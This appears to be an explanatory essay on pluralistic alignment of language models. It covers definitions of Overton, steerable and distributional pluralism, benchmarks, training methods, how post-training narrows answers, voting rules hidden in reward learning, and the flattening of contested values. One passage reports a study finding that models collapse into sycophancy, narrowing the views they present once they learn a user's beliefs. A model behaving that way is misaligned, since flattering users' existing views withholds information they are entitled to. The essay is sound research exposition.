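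A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no answer in common. At 0.30, the chatbot would have to change 30 answers in 100 to match the public, 22 from burial to cremation and 8 from burial to donation. Sorensen and colleagues suggest several other measures, including the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. On that measure, the chatbot's distance from the public is 0.30 with base-2 logarithms, or 0.25 with natural logarithms.

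Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of positions that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues define the window W(x) as the set of all reasonable answers to a question x. They distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, which can be conclusively verified or which nearly everyone accepts. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning its response contains every answer in the window and nothing outside it. If burial, cremation and donation are all reasonable, the chatbot should present all three every time, and the percentages no longer matter.

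A chatbot that matched the survey exactly would therefore still fail this test, because each user would hear only one option. One that always presented all three would fail the distributional test, since few people answer a survey question that way. Sorensen and colleagues accept that the two aims can conflict and that a single model may not meet every definition.

In steerable pluralism, developers choose a set of attributes, such as religions, schools of thought or particular values, and a model qualifies if its response faithfully reflects whichever attribute the user names. If a user asks for a traditional Hindu view, the chatbot should explain cremation, and if a user asks for the view of someone who puts medical research first, it should explain donation. The definition does not restrict the default answer, so the chatbot that recommends burial 90 per cent of the time could pass, and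 one that matched the survey could fail if it gave the same mix of answers whatever the user asked for.

Each definition suits different uses. Distributional pluralism helps researchers test a survey on a model before paying people to answer it, but Sorensen and colleagues do not want it used in customer support. It also would not suit a woman whose mother has just died, if the chatbot recommended body donation to one user in ten merely because a tenth of the country prefers it. An account of the options or an answer from within her own tradition would serve her better.

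### Three kinds of benchmark

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Most benchmarks produce a single score, but Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds that do not. A multi-objective benchmark reports a separate score for each objective. One model beats another only if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one, and the models that no other model beats share the top of the leaderboard. If one model scores 9 for tact and 5 for accuracy, and another scores 5 for tact and 9 for accuracy, neither beats the other, so both can be at the top. Anyone who wants a single winner has to state how much tact matters relative to accuracy.

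A trade-off steerable benchmark uses several such weightings and tests whether one model can adjust to each on request. If *f* is a weighting and M_f is the model steered towards it, the benchmark can add up *f*(M_f) over all the weightings. A model that does well under one weighting but cannot adjust to the others will get a low total.

A jury-pluralistic benchmark models how each member of a chosen jury would rate a response, then combines the ratings by a stated rule, called a welfare function. Suppose three jurors rate a brisk, practical answer about funerals 9, 9 and 2, and a gentler one 6, 6 and 6. The brisk answer wins on the average, 6.7 to 6, but the gentle one wins if the rule counts only the least satisfied juror, 6 to 2. In "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment", Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that shifts from the average to the least satisfied juror as a single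 parameter rises from zero to infinity. Someone still has to choose how to weigh the jurors, but stating the rule makes that choice visible. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of benchmark that combine scores assume that values can be traded off, which many value pluralists deny.

### Asking the model for another view

The easiest way to make a model represent more values is to change the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. A developer can instruct the model to reflect diverse values, or describe one perspective and tell the model to answer from it. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tried the first method on several models and found no consistent improvement. The models often followed an "on the one hand, on the other hand, therefore" template.

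A model can also give a narrower answer when a user reveals something about herself. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada and colleagues (2026) split people's answers in online discussions into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's response covered. Coverage fell systematically when the model knew what the user believed, which they call a collapse of pluralism through sycophancy. If the grieving woman mentions that her family has always buried its dead, she may hear less about alternatives to burial.

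Given this finding, two of the definitions conflict. Under Overton pluralism, the family's custom should make no difference to the range of options. Under steerable pluralism, her remark might be a request to answer within that custom, in which case a model that ignored it would be unhelpful. A person would probably work out from her tone which she wanted, or ask. The definitions don't explain how to tell, because they assume that somebody has already specified the attribute.

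### Adding models for particular communities

Feng and colleagues' method, modular pluralism, adds smaller community models to a large one, so that no single model has to represent every outlook. They built six smaller models by further training copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, each on either news or social media from the American left, centre or right. The large model needs no retraining, so the method can work with a commercial model whose weights are secret, and a developer who notices that a community is missing can add a model for it.

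The collaboration takes a different form for each kind of pluralism. For Overton pluralism, every community model writes a comment on the user's question, and the large model summarises all the comments in one answer. For steerable pluralism, the large model picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on that. For distributional pluralism, it reads the comments one at a time and works out its answer probabilities *d* after each. The system then averages these, giving each community *i* a weight *w* equal to its share of the population:

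d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_k d_k

In the funeral example, three community models could favour burial, cremation and donation, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the large model always followed the comments, its answers would match the survey's 60/30/10 split. If it still chose burial three times in ten after reading a comment in favour of something else, the split would be 72/21/7, a total variation distance of 0.12 from the survey. The method therefore depends on the large model following the comments, and Feng and colleagues found that it generally did.

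"Modular Pluralism" reports that its method raised the coverage of relevant values by 68.5 per cent on average. Five human annotators judged its answers more pluralistic, with moderate agreement among themselves. The gains in steering were smaller. On a set of American survey questions, ChatGPT matched the most common answer of a named social group 53.1 per cent of the time alone and 56.4 per cent with the community models. The match improved most for groups defined by political party, as one would expect from community models trained on partisan media.

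One of the two distributional tests does not compare the system with a real population. It used moral dilemmas, and the target for a hard dilemma was an even split between the two options, whatever people might choose. The other test used surveys from many countries and is better evidence. The choice of community texts is also a difficulty, because a left-wing newspaper is written by journalists and may represent its readers badly. A community that publishes little would be even harder to represent, although the method is meant to help such communities.

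### Rewarding a model for coverage

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train one small model to cover many views without extra models or special instructions. They started with a collection of 218,000 social situations, each with a list of perspectives on it. They removed near-duplicates and made sure every situation had at least five distinct perspectives. They also trained a program to score how close two sentences are in meaning.

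The model first learns from examples to answer with a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers for each situation, and a program pairs the perspectives in each answer with those on a reference list. A pair counts only if each sentence is the other's closest match and the two are similar enough, and no sentence can count twice. The main reward is for coverage, the share of reference perspectives that the answer matched. A second reward, with a fifth of the weight, is for uniqueness, the share of the answer's listed perspectives that are distinct. A small third reward is for following the format. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

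Suppose the reference list has one perspective for each of the three funeral options, and the model lists three perspectives: respect for the body through burial, the same point about burial in other words, and the land that cremation saves. The model has matched two of the three reference perspectives, and two of its own three are distinct, so coverage and uniqueness are both 2/3. Fu and colleagues found that the uniqueness reward mattered more than its weight suggests. Without it, answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, because a model that writes more will match more of the list by accident.

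On Fu and colleagues' own test set, an eight-billion-weight model scored 21.0 out of 100 for coverage before this training and 27.3 with an explicit instruction to be pluralistic. After training, it scored 47.2 without the instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 39.2 with the instruction, and so did a version of modular pluralism. The comparison favours the trained model because its training and test situations came from the same collection. The score also measures coverage only of perspectives that ChatGPT originally wrote and human annotators accepted. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the collection may lean towards the values of majority groups.

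For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the census by age, sex, ethnicity and party, and gave each of them three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote their own view, voted on what others had written, and rated on a five-point scale how well answers from eight language models represented them. The researchers then used the votes to sort participants into opinion groups. A model covers a group's viewpoint if the group rates the model's answer at least 4 on average, and the model's OvertonScore is the average share of viewpoints covered.

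Participants' votes on whether to tighten gun control produced six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the supporters of stricter laws (about 61 per cent) and one mixed position (about 5 per cent) would score 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also offer a version weighted by group size, on which the same answer would score about 0.66. The eight models averaged 0.39 out of a possible 1 on the unweighted score. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered when any one of the eight models covered it, the score would have been only 0.69.

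In the weighted results, a hypothetical model that always represented only the largest group would score 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that ratings vary more in large groups, since people who hold the same view do not always agree on whether an answer represents it. If so, a score of 0.39 partly reflects this disagreement, as well as the views the models left out.

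Fu and colleagues also tested their models on an adapted version of this benchmark, with a language model in place of the human raters. The trained model scored 0.428, against 0.337 for the same model with only the instruction, so the training carried over to new questions. But the trained model no longer had its large lead over GPT-5.4, which scored 0.441.

### Does post-training narrow a model's answers?

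These methods try to restore variety that ordinary post-training is thought to have removed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback could remove it because, at the optimum, the probability of an answer is its probability before post-training multiplied by e^(β*r*) and rescaled, where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. If a pretrained model favours burial over cremation by 2 to 1, as the public does, training raises the ratio to about 11 to 1 once β times the difference in reward reaches 1.73. A reward gap of 0.41, which can result when six in ten raters prefer burial, is enough if β is a little over 4. With still stronger training, cremation and donation almost disappear, even though the raters' preferences have not changed.

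In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys to pretrained and post-trained versions of several models, and compared the answers with those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is larger when two sets of answers are less alike, rose between Google's Gemma and the American public from 0.36 before post-training to 0.52 after it. For one version of Meta's Llama 2 it rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and for GPT-3 only from 0.40 to 0.42. Results on a personality questionnaire were similar, except that GPT-3 moved closer to people, and the researchers were not sure which pretrained version to compare it with.

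The American and Japanese publics are only 0.26 apart, closer to each other than even the pretrained models were to either. Post-training therefore made a poor match worse. Sorensen and colleagues claimed only that current techniques *can* reduce distributional pluralism, and they called for larger experiments.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpreted the loss of variety after post-training more favorably. They asked Llama 2 open-ended questions, including 434 short questions on controversial topics, and took five answers to each from the pretrained and the post-trained version. The post-trained answers resembled one another about twice as much and were eleven times as long. They used GPT-4 to check whether the pretrained answers contained anything that the post-trained one had missed. When they did, the extra material was usually unhelpful,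 such as an irrelevant block of computer data. Answers that argued only yes or no became rarer, and answers that presented both sides became more common. On this view, post-training discards bad answers and combines the good ones into one long answer, changing pluralism from distributional to Overton.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a multiple-choice test makes a model pick one option and so cannot detect whether it would have explained three. But presenting both sides is a weak standard. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control, so an answer that gave one argument for each side might satisfy supporters of only two of them. The model that judged what was worth keeping was also post-trained, so it may share the preferences that post-training instils.

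Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how the variety of answers from Olmo 3 models changed at each stage of post-training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate versions of these models, and the study took 16 answers to each prompt from 13 of them, across 15 kinds of task. One line of models learned to reason from examples written by only two other models, and the variety of meaning in its answers fell by 62 per cent during that first stage. In a line trained on more varied examples, variety fell by 38 per cent in the first stage and by another 23 percentage points in the next, which used preference ratings. Both lines ended with little more than a third of their original variety. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, kept 93 per cent.

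The choice of examples therefore seems to matter as much as the method. On tasks where answers can be right or wrong, Karouzos and colleagues also separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among right ones. When they counted only correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss remained on one test of following instructions and 38 per cent on one programming test. Lake and colleagues were right that some of the lost variety consists of poor answers, but the proportion depends on the task.

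Questions of value have no answer key, so this separation is impossible where it would be most useful. On a set of contested questions, the two-teacher line lost 78 per cent of its variety, one of the steepest falls in the study. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of its teachers. But their measure compares whole answers, so two long answers that both explained burial, cremation and donation would look almost identical. The same fall would be expected whether the model had begun to present fewer views overall or to cover more views in each answer.

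*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by testing whether a model can still give the other answer when asked. The researchers used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, one for each end of a cultural scale, such as individualism and collectivism. Six such scales describe culture crudely, and a critic could call them an example of the ontological flattening Mushkani objects to, but they allow a clean experiment. The researchers trained copies of three models towards one end of each scale. At intervals they checked which action the model chose by default, whether it would choose from either point of view when instructed, and whether it could recognise which action belonged to which view.

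The models soon favoured the side they were trained on by default, even in areas of life that training had not covered. They also became steadily worse at arguing or choosing from the other side on request, though this happened later when they answered in their own words. Refusals explained only a small part of this failure; mostly, the models no longer recognised which action the other view recommended. Dierking and colleagues then trained one model further on recognition alone. On new questions, both recognition and steering (taking the other side on request) rose from near zero to more than 90 per cent, while the model's default changed little. The researchers note that the recognition and steering prompts were worded alike, which may account for part of the recovery.

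This is the best evidence that post-training can do more than polish a model's answers, and can remove views that a user asks for by name. It does not show that commercial chatbots have lost such views, because Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on a one-sided signal, while real post-training combines many aims. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) supports the broader claim with tests on three existing model families, in which ordinary post-training helped models use what they knew but made them less able to adjust to an unfamiliar range of answers. The paper's alternative post-training method often left models more flexible than either pretraining alone or the usual methods did.

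Dierking and colleagues also propose that developers set a target for how often each view should appear and train the model to maximise reward while staying near it. They prove that the best such model changes only how often each view appears, and that answers within a view are as good as they would be after ordinary training. Each view's resulting share is a compromise, proportional to p^(1−α) × q^α, where *p* is its share after ordinary training, *q* is its target share, and α is between 0 and 1. If ordinary training gives 90/8/2 and the target is 60/30/10, then α = 0.5 gives about 79/17/5. So far they have tried a practical version in only two settings, where it moved one model's answers closer to the target, and someone still has to choose that target.

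### Who decides what is reasonable?

In the funeral example, a tenth of the public favours donation. The popularity test counts donation as a reasonable answer if enough people agree with it, but Sorensen and colleagues do not say how many are enough. If a developer sets the minimum at 15 per cent, a perfectly Overton-pluralistic chatbot will mention burial and cremation but leave out donation. Sky burial, in which the body is left on a mountainside for vultures, would not meet any likely minimum in a European survey, yet many Tibetan Buddhists practise it for serious religious reasons. The window therefore depends on which population is surveyed as much as on the cut-off.

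Sorensen and colleagues raise much of this objection themselves. Expert judges are slow and expensive, and a badly drawn window creates false balance by presenting a baseless view alongside a well-supported one. They suggest that the model could state how much support each answer has, but admit that current models do this poorly. They also acknowledge that pluralism may never be completely neutral, though they think it is fairer than giving one answer.

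Later researchers have tried to hand the decision to other people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used participants' votes to form the groups, which is better than having researchers guess at them, but the researchers still chose the questions, the country and the rating that counts as coverage, and an algorithm decided the number of groups. A survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), suggests a separate window for each group of people, since one list does not suit everyone. It also warns that a model can raise its coverage by adding views that nobody holds, so a test has to check that people actually hold them.

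*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes considering "legitimate stakeholders", meaning groups whose welfare, rights, role, expertise or responsibilities a decision materially affects. A small religious community would then have a say on a law about funerals, while a large public with no stake in it would not. This seems a better guide than the size of each group, though it works less well for a private question that doesn't involve a decision, and people will disagree over who is affected.

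Even if people agreed on the window, covering more of it would not always be better. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that the OvertonScore can only rise as an answer includes more perspectives. Adding one group's view may make another group like the answer less, and longer answers are harder to read. A mourner, for example, might have to read about nine traditions before reaching her own.

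Steering lets the user pick the perspective, but developers still decide which perspectives are available. Sorensen and colleagues would exclude some, such as hate speech, and they recognise that this choice can be as arbitrary as deciding which answers are reasonable. They also warn of stereotyping. A request for "the Hindu view" of funerals treats more than a billion people as having one opinion, and a faithful answer might need to include a range of reasonable views. They suggest testing attributes in combination, which helps only if testers think of the right combinations.

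Existing models already have limits on which views they will express. *POW* (2025) maps these limits by telling models to take on extreme political positions and recording what they will say. Developers may have chosen some of the limits and created others by accident, as Dierking and colleagues did when their models lost the ability to recognise the opposite view. A user who asks for a perspective and gets a weak version of it cannot tell whether the limit was deliberate.

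Sorensen and colleagues' general reply is that these choices are difficult but necessary, because a definition that did not require anyone to name a population or draw a window would be too vague to measure anything. They aimed to make the choices explicit, not to say whom a model should represent, and they ask researchers to justify each choice carefully. This reply works well for a benchmark, because other researchers can read the justification and dispute it. It works less well for a chatbot sold to the public, where the developer draws the window and the user sees only the answer. If a Tibetan family in Zurich asks about funerals and is told only about burial, cremation and donation, they cannot find out that somebody set a minimum, or what it was.

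## What is lost when different values are put into one system's terms?

A developer who sets a minimum standard for reasonable answers excludes some views before any user asks a question. Other views are lost earlier, when developers turn people's judgements into training data. Some of this loss comes from aggregation, which combines many judgements into one score or decision. The rest occurs because raters can judge only what the form asks about. For example, a city that asks residents to rate park designs on safety and comfort may combine the ratings well and still not learn that one man values the park because his late wife used to go there.

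### How a reward score counts votes

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when raters disagree and developers pool their comparisons anonymously, the scores fitted in reinforcement learning from human feedback rank answers in the same order as the Borda count. Under this voting rule, a voter's last choice gets no points, the next one up gets one point, and so on.

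Suppose a developer has three answers to a question about a mother's funeral. A recommends burial, B explains both burial and cremation, and C recommends cremation. Of 100 raters, 55 prefer A to B and B to C, while 45 prefer B to C and C to A. The points are:

A: 55 × 2 + 45 × 0 = 110

B: 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145

C: 55 × 0 + 45 × 1 = 45

B wins, although 55 of the 100 raters prefer A to B.

This happens because the scores predict how often raters will prefer each answer, and the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If raters compare every pair equally often, an answer with more wins therefore gets a higher score, and its number of wins is its Borda count. The best fit puts B about 0.53 above A, and A about 0.99 above C. These scores give each answer the right number of wins but get all three pairwise preferences wrong. They imply that 63 per cent of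 raters prefer B to A, when only 45 per cent do; that 73 per cent prefer A to C, when 55 per cent do; and that 82 per cent prefer B to C, when all of them do.

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and scores that are free to take any value. Real training only approximates these conditions, and how often each pair is compared can change which option scores highest. If raters compared A with B more than four and a half times as often as they compared either of them with C, A would have the highest score, even though the raters' preferences were the same. The result is secure under the proof's assumptions. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) contains its own proof, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats the equivalence as known.

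B may be a reasonable winner, since no rater puts it last and 45 put A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as a rule that favours consensus candidates and smooths over sharp disagreement, and here it does both. C's effect on the result is harder to defend. Everyone prefers B to C, yet if the developer had never shown C to the raters, A would have beaten B by 55 to 45. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, in an example with five people choosing a colour. In preference training, the weak answers are often whatever the model happened to produce, so the outcome can depend partly on chance.

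Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If 36 of the 55 who favour A pretended to like B least, A would win by 110 points to 109. Paid raters who see two answers at a time are unlikely to work out this tactic, but an organised group of users pressing a feedback button might.

Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose that in every 100 students, 80 lose one unit of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grants, and 20 gain 20 units. Mentioning them does 400 units of good and 80 of harm, but loses the vote by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no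 method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. If people's differences affect every answer in the same way, the fitted scores rank answers by average benefit, but this is least likely on questions of value, where particular answers divide particular groups. They also warn that a system that gave more weight to strong feelings would cater to the people with the most extreme ones.

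### Other ways to count

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning, in which the model estimates a range of scores for each answer, for instance by a mean and a variance, instead of a single score. An answer that 55 people love and 45 people like least should get a wide range. The researchers tested the method on a dataset that mixed comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about avoiding harm, without telling the model which were which. Differences between answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in estimated scores after training on helpfulness alone, 77 per cent after training on harm alone, and 53 per cent after training on both. The method can therefore reveal a disagreement that nobody has labelled. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the divisive answers or penalise them. A penalty makes sense when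 the disagreement is about danger, but on moral questions it would push a chatbot towards the answers that offend the fewest people.

Another remedy is to change the voting rule. Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, offers many such rules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of training on preferences already contains one, so developers choose a rule whether or not they think about it.

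Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries, which pick answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer or mixture of answers would on average win a majority against the lottery. If one answer beats every other head to head, the lottery always picks it. The method is most useful when majorities go in a circle. Suppose one rater ranks burial first, then cremation, then donation. A second ranks donation first, then burial, then cremation, and a third ranks cremation first, then donation, then burial. Burial then beats cremation, cremation beats donation, and donation beats burial, each by two to one. No set of scores can represent a circle, but the lottery gives each option a one-third probability. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that circles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, at least under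 general preferences. Real preferences are often more orderly. For example, majorities would not go in a circle if all raters ranked the options by closeness to their own positions on a single line from traditional to modern.

Among the 100 raters, A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so the lottery would always choose A, and 45 raters would always get the answer they like least. Choosing answers in proportion to the raters' first choices would give A 55 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* argues for roughly this kind of proportionality. Each rule protects something that another gives up. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem, which shows that no rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

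*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a stranger failure, which Ge and colleagues proved in 2024. If the score can depend only on a weighted sum of fixed features, the usual fitting method can rank one answer below another that every rater likes less. A Borda count never does this, because an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets more points. The proof uses two answers whose features differ only slightly, though every rater cares about the difference. What the system loses therefore depends partly on how it describes people's options.

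### When the category is the problem

Mushkani calls the loss caused by a system's categories ontological flattening. An AI system's ontology here is its working account of what exists, what can be measured and what counts as evidence. Flattening turns a contested meaning that depends on a particular place and history into a restricted category, proxy, aggregation rule or benchmark target, which people then treat as neutral and find hard to challenge. The definition includes aggregation rules, so it would cover a Borda count that nobody was allowed to question. But Mushkani's main complaint is that research on pluralism usually takes the categories as given.

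He sets four conditions for flattening, which the concept of safety can illustrate. First, the concept must be contested or depend on its context. To one resident, a safe park has bright lights and open views, while to a teenager sleeping rough it has a corner where nobody will move him on. Second, the system must fix the concept in one restricted form, such as a lighting score. Third, disagreement, uncertainty or context must then disappear, turn into noise or become unavailable to whoever uses the result. Fourth, the people affected must have no real standing to contest or revise the choice, before or after the system is in use. If the council published the teenager's objection next to the score and had to reconsider when he appealed, this would not count as flattening.

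Flattening differs from bias as people usually understand it. A biased system applies a category wrongly, for example by scoring well-lit streets in poor districts as dark. A system that measured lighting perfectly everywhere could still flatten safety, because flattening, for Mushkani, concerns whether the category should have authority at all.

One of Mushkani's cases shows how this can happen even when researchers ask people what they mean. The project interviewed 28 people, had 12 raters judge how inclusive 20 streets were, and trained a model that it then applied to about 45,000 street images. Participants associated inclusivity with accessibility, activity, acceptance, safety and belonging. Mushkani warns that the model can shift the meaning towards visible aesthetics, since its only input is pictures. A photograph can show flower boxes outside a shop but not whether the shopkeeper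 is polite to a woman in a headscarf. Adding more photographs would not help, and Hui made a similar point about the hope that more data will make AI fair.

Mushkani distinguishes outcome pluralism from procedural pluralism. Outcome pluralism is diversity in what a system produces, and it covers Overton, steerable and distributional models. Procedural pluralism means that the people affected share authority over how to frame the problem, which categories and evidence to use, how to combine judgements, and when to revise them. He considers consultation insufficient because it only gives people a chance to speak, whereas a right to pause a release, or to appeal to a named person who has to reply, gives them some power.

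A chatbot could present every reasonable view of funerals even if it was trained by raters who were asked only which answer was more "helpful", a criterion that mourners did not choose. It would have outcome pluralism without procedural pluralism. The reverse is also possible, since a congregation with full control over its own chatbot might decide that it should give only one answer.

### Inclusive public space in Montreal

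Mushkani's most detailed case is a project to teach an image generator what inclusive public space looks like. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked with 30 community organisations in Montreal over two years. In six workshops, 28 participants compared photographs of public spaces and described their reactions, which produced 634 concepts. Participants and researchers merged these into 35 criteria and then, after another workshop and 34 interviews, into six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

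Eighteen people then compared pairs of images made by Stable Diffusion XL, a model that turns text into pictures. Each screen showed two images and three of the six criteria, picked at random, because participants in a trial had found it too difficult to judge all six at once. For each criterion, the rater moved a slider towards the better image or left it in the middle. The full dataset has 37,710 comparisons across 13,462 images.

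The researchers trained the generator by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model using pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. DPO needs one winner per pair, so when a rater's sliders favored different images, the researchers chose the image favored by the majority of them. A rater who chose the left image for comfort and invitingness but the right one for inclusivity was recorded as preferring the left. The researchers also left neutral judgements out of the training.

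When participants compared the trained model with the original, they favoured the trained model about 700 times and the original about 300 times, and were neutral about 1,100 times. *LIVS* gives the total as 2,200, but these figures add up to 2,100, the total in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), a later account of the project. The training clearly had an effect, since when participants had a preference, they chose the trained model about seven times in ten. Although the project was about inclusion, the training tended to help most on criteria with many judgements, such as comfort and invitingness, while neutral judgements were most common for inclusivity and diversity. The trained model's images had clearer paths and more seating, but did not consistently show ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages.

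*The urban right to AI* (2026) treats the neutral judgements as evidence of ambiguity and contested values, but the images may also have been too similar. Prompts written by participants led to fewer neutral judgements than prompts written by a language model, apparently because they produced images that were easier to tell apart. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that some participants could not see differences in inclusivity at all. Any of these explanations could account for a slider left in the middle.

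Two participants who joined after the workshops had settled the six criteria showed no clear preference for the trained model, while most of the others preferred it at least slightly. Two people cannot establish much, but if the pattern held, it would suggest that those who had argued about "inclusivity" together shared an understanding of it that newcomers did not get from the word alone.

The project only partly meets Mushkani's four conditions. Participants helped to choose the six criteria, and the dataset preserves their separate judgements. The drastic step was reducing three sliders to one winner, which the training method required but nobody in the workshops had asked for. Mushkani claims only that a risk of compression remains. He suggests learning a separate set of preferences for each criterion and training the model to reproduce neutral judgements too. He also says his evidence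 only partly shows whether participants kept any authority over how others later used the results.

Mushkani acknowledges that the wider theory has modest support. His three cases are companion studies from his own research, which he chose because they were relevant and their materials were available. He uses them to illustrate mechanisms rather than to prove them. He also proposes an audit framework, Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance, in which auditors check, for instance, whether people can contest a system's categories and who has to answer their objections. Nobody has yet shown that two auditors would reach the same findings with it, or that using it improves a system.

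### When is simplification legitimate?

The natural reply is that any computational system leaves something out. Even one that kept all 634 concepts would omit others, and one that omitted nothing would be of no use to a planner. Mushkani accepts this and considers an abstraction legitimate if its scope is limited, its makers document their reasons and record known alternatives and dissent, and the people affected can appeal it or have it revised. By that standard, the six criteria might well be legitimate for a neighbourhood sketching ideas for its own square, but probably not for a ministry ranking every park in the country for funding.

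The test sensibly allows the same category to be harmless in one use and harmful in another. But it mostly judges procedure, so a bad category might pass if the process behind it was well documented. Residents could agree, after an exemplary consultation, that a safe park is one without loitering teenagers. Mushkani partly anticipates this problem. He wants public, rights-respecting limits on what a process may adopt, and says that a public-space model should not treat the presence of marginalised people as a danger.

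The test has a more basic problem with general-purpose chatbots, which have an almost unlimited scope and affect almost everyone. It suits systems with a definite place and task much better than the products most people use. Even when it suits a system, the test makes demands on participants, and Mushkani warns of unpaid labour and consultation fatigue.

*Embracing Contradiction* proposes keeping several conflicting measures of a contested concept, a more technical way to lose less. Suppose a court uses a program to predict which defendants will reoffend. In each of two groups, 80 per cent of the defendants it flags reoffend, and it misses 20 per cent of those who reoffend. By these two measures, it treats the groups equally. But if half of the first group reoffends and a fifth of the second, it wrongly flags 20 per cent of those who do not reoffend in the first group and 5 per cent in the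 second. When the groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfect predictor could equalise all three figures. Each figure reflects something people mean by fairness, so a court that reported only one would leave out the others.

The proposal is practical, since the paper cites work on 18 real datasets in which many models nearly satisfied conflicting measures once the researchers allowed small disparities. It helps with concepts that already have measures, but none of the three figures expresses the objection of a defendant who thinks it unfair for a court to judge him by what other people did.

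### Why incommensurable values matter

Berlin denied that all values share a common unit. If they did, both kinds of loss would be errors of measurement. A better voting rule would come closer to the true total, and a city that had left belonging out of its criteria could make up for it with enough comfort. In a passage reprinted as *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, Berlin wrote that people choose between "ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute", where pursuing some means sacrificing others. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) also wrote that when people agree on ends, only technical questions about means are left. Choosing between the Borda count and a maximal lottery would be a technical question if the 100 raters agreed about what a good answer was for. They don't, so choosing the rule is a political decision, even if the person choosing thinks of it as engineering.

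Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, notes that philosophers use "incommensurable" for many loosely related ideas. In a weak sense, it means that two options have no shared unit. In a stronger sense, it means that neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better, but it doesn't seem to. Two options with the same score can't be related this way, because any improvement to one puts it ahead.

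Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Chang thinks the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, so people can still compare them. Others think one career may be better but we don't know which, or that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. The argument about AI holds on most of these views. If the careers are on a par or "better" is vague, a score that puts the law career ahead by 0.02 is false precision. Such a score could be right only if there is a definite ranking that we don't know, and then the developer would still have no way to tell.

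Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies this to AI systems that make decisions for people by optimising several objectives at once. A system that maximises a single score treats any two options as either ranked or equal, so it cannot recognise a hard choice, where they are neither. Training on people's choices doesn't solve the problem, because someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have talked herself into a preference while deciding, and the data would be the same in each case. Wang grants that a language model can describe a choice as hard, but points out that its developers still used a single score to trade off their own objectives during training.

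Keeping the objectives separate only postpones the difficulty. A system can list the options that no other option beats on every objective, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that it must eventually act on one of them. To choose, it needs a hidden weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human decision every time. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that when several groups have a stake in a system, a hard choice becomes political, because the groups differ in interests and power as well as in how they weigh the options.

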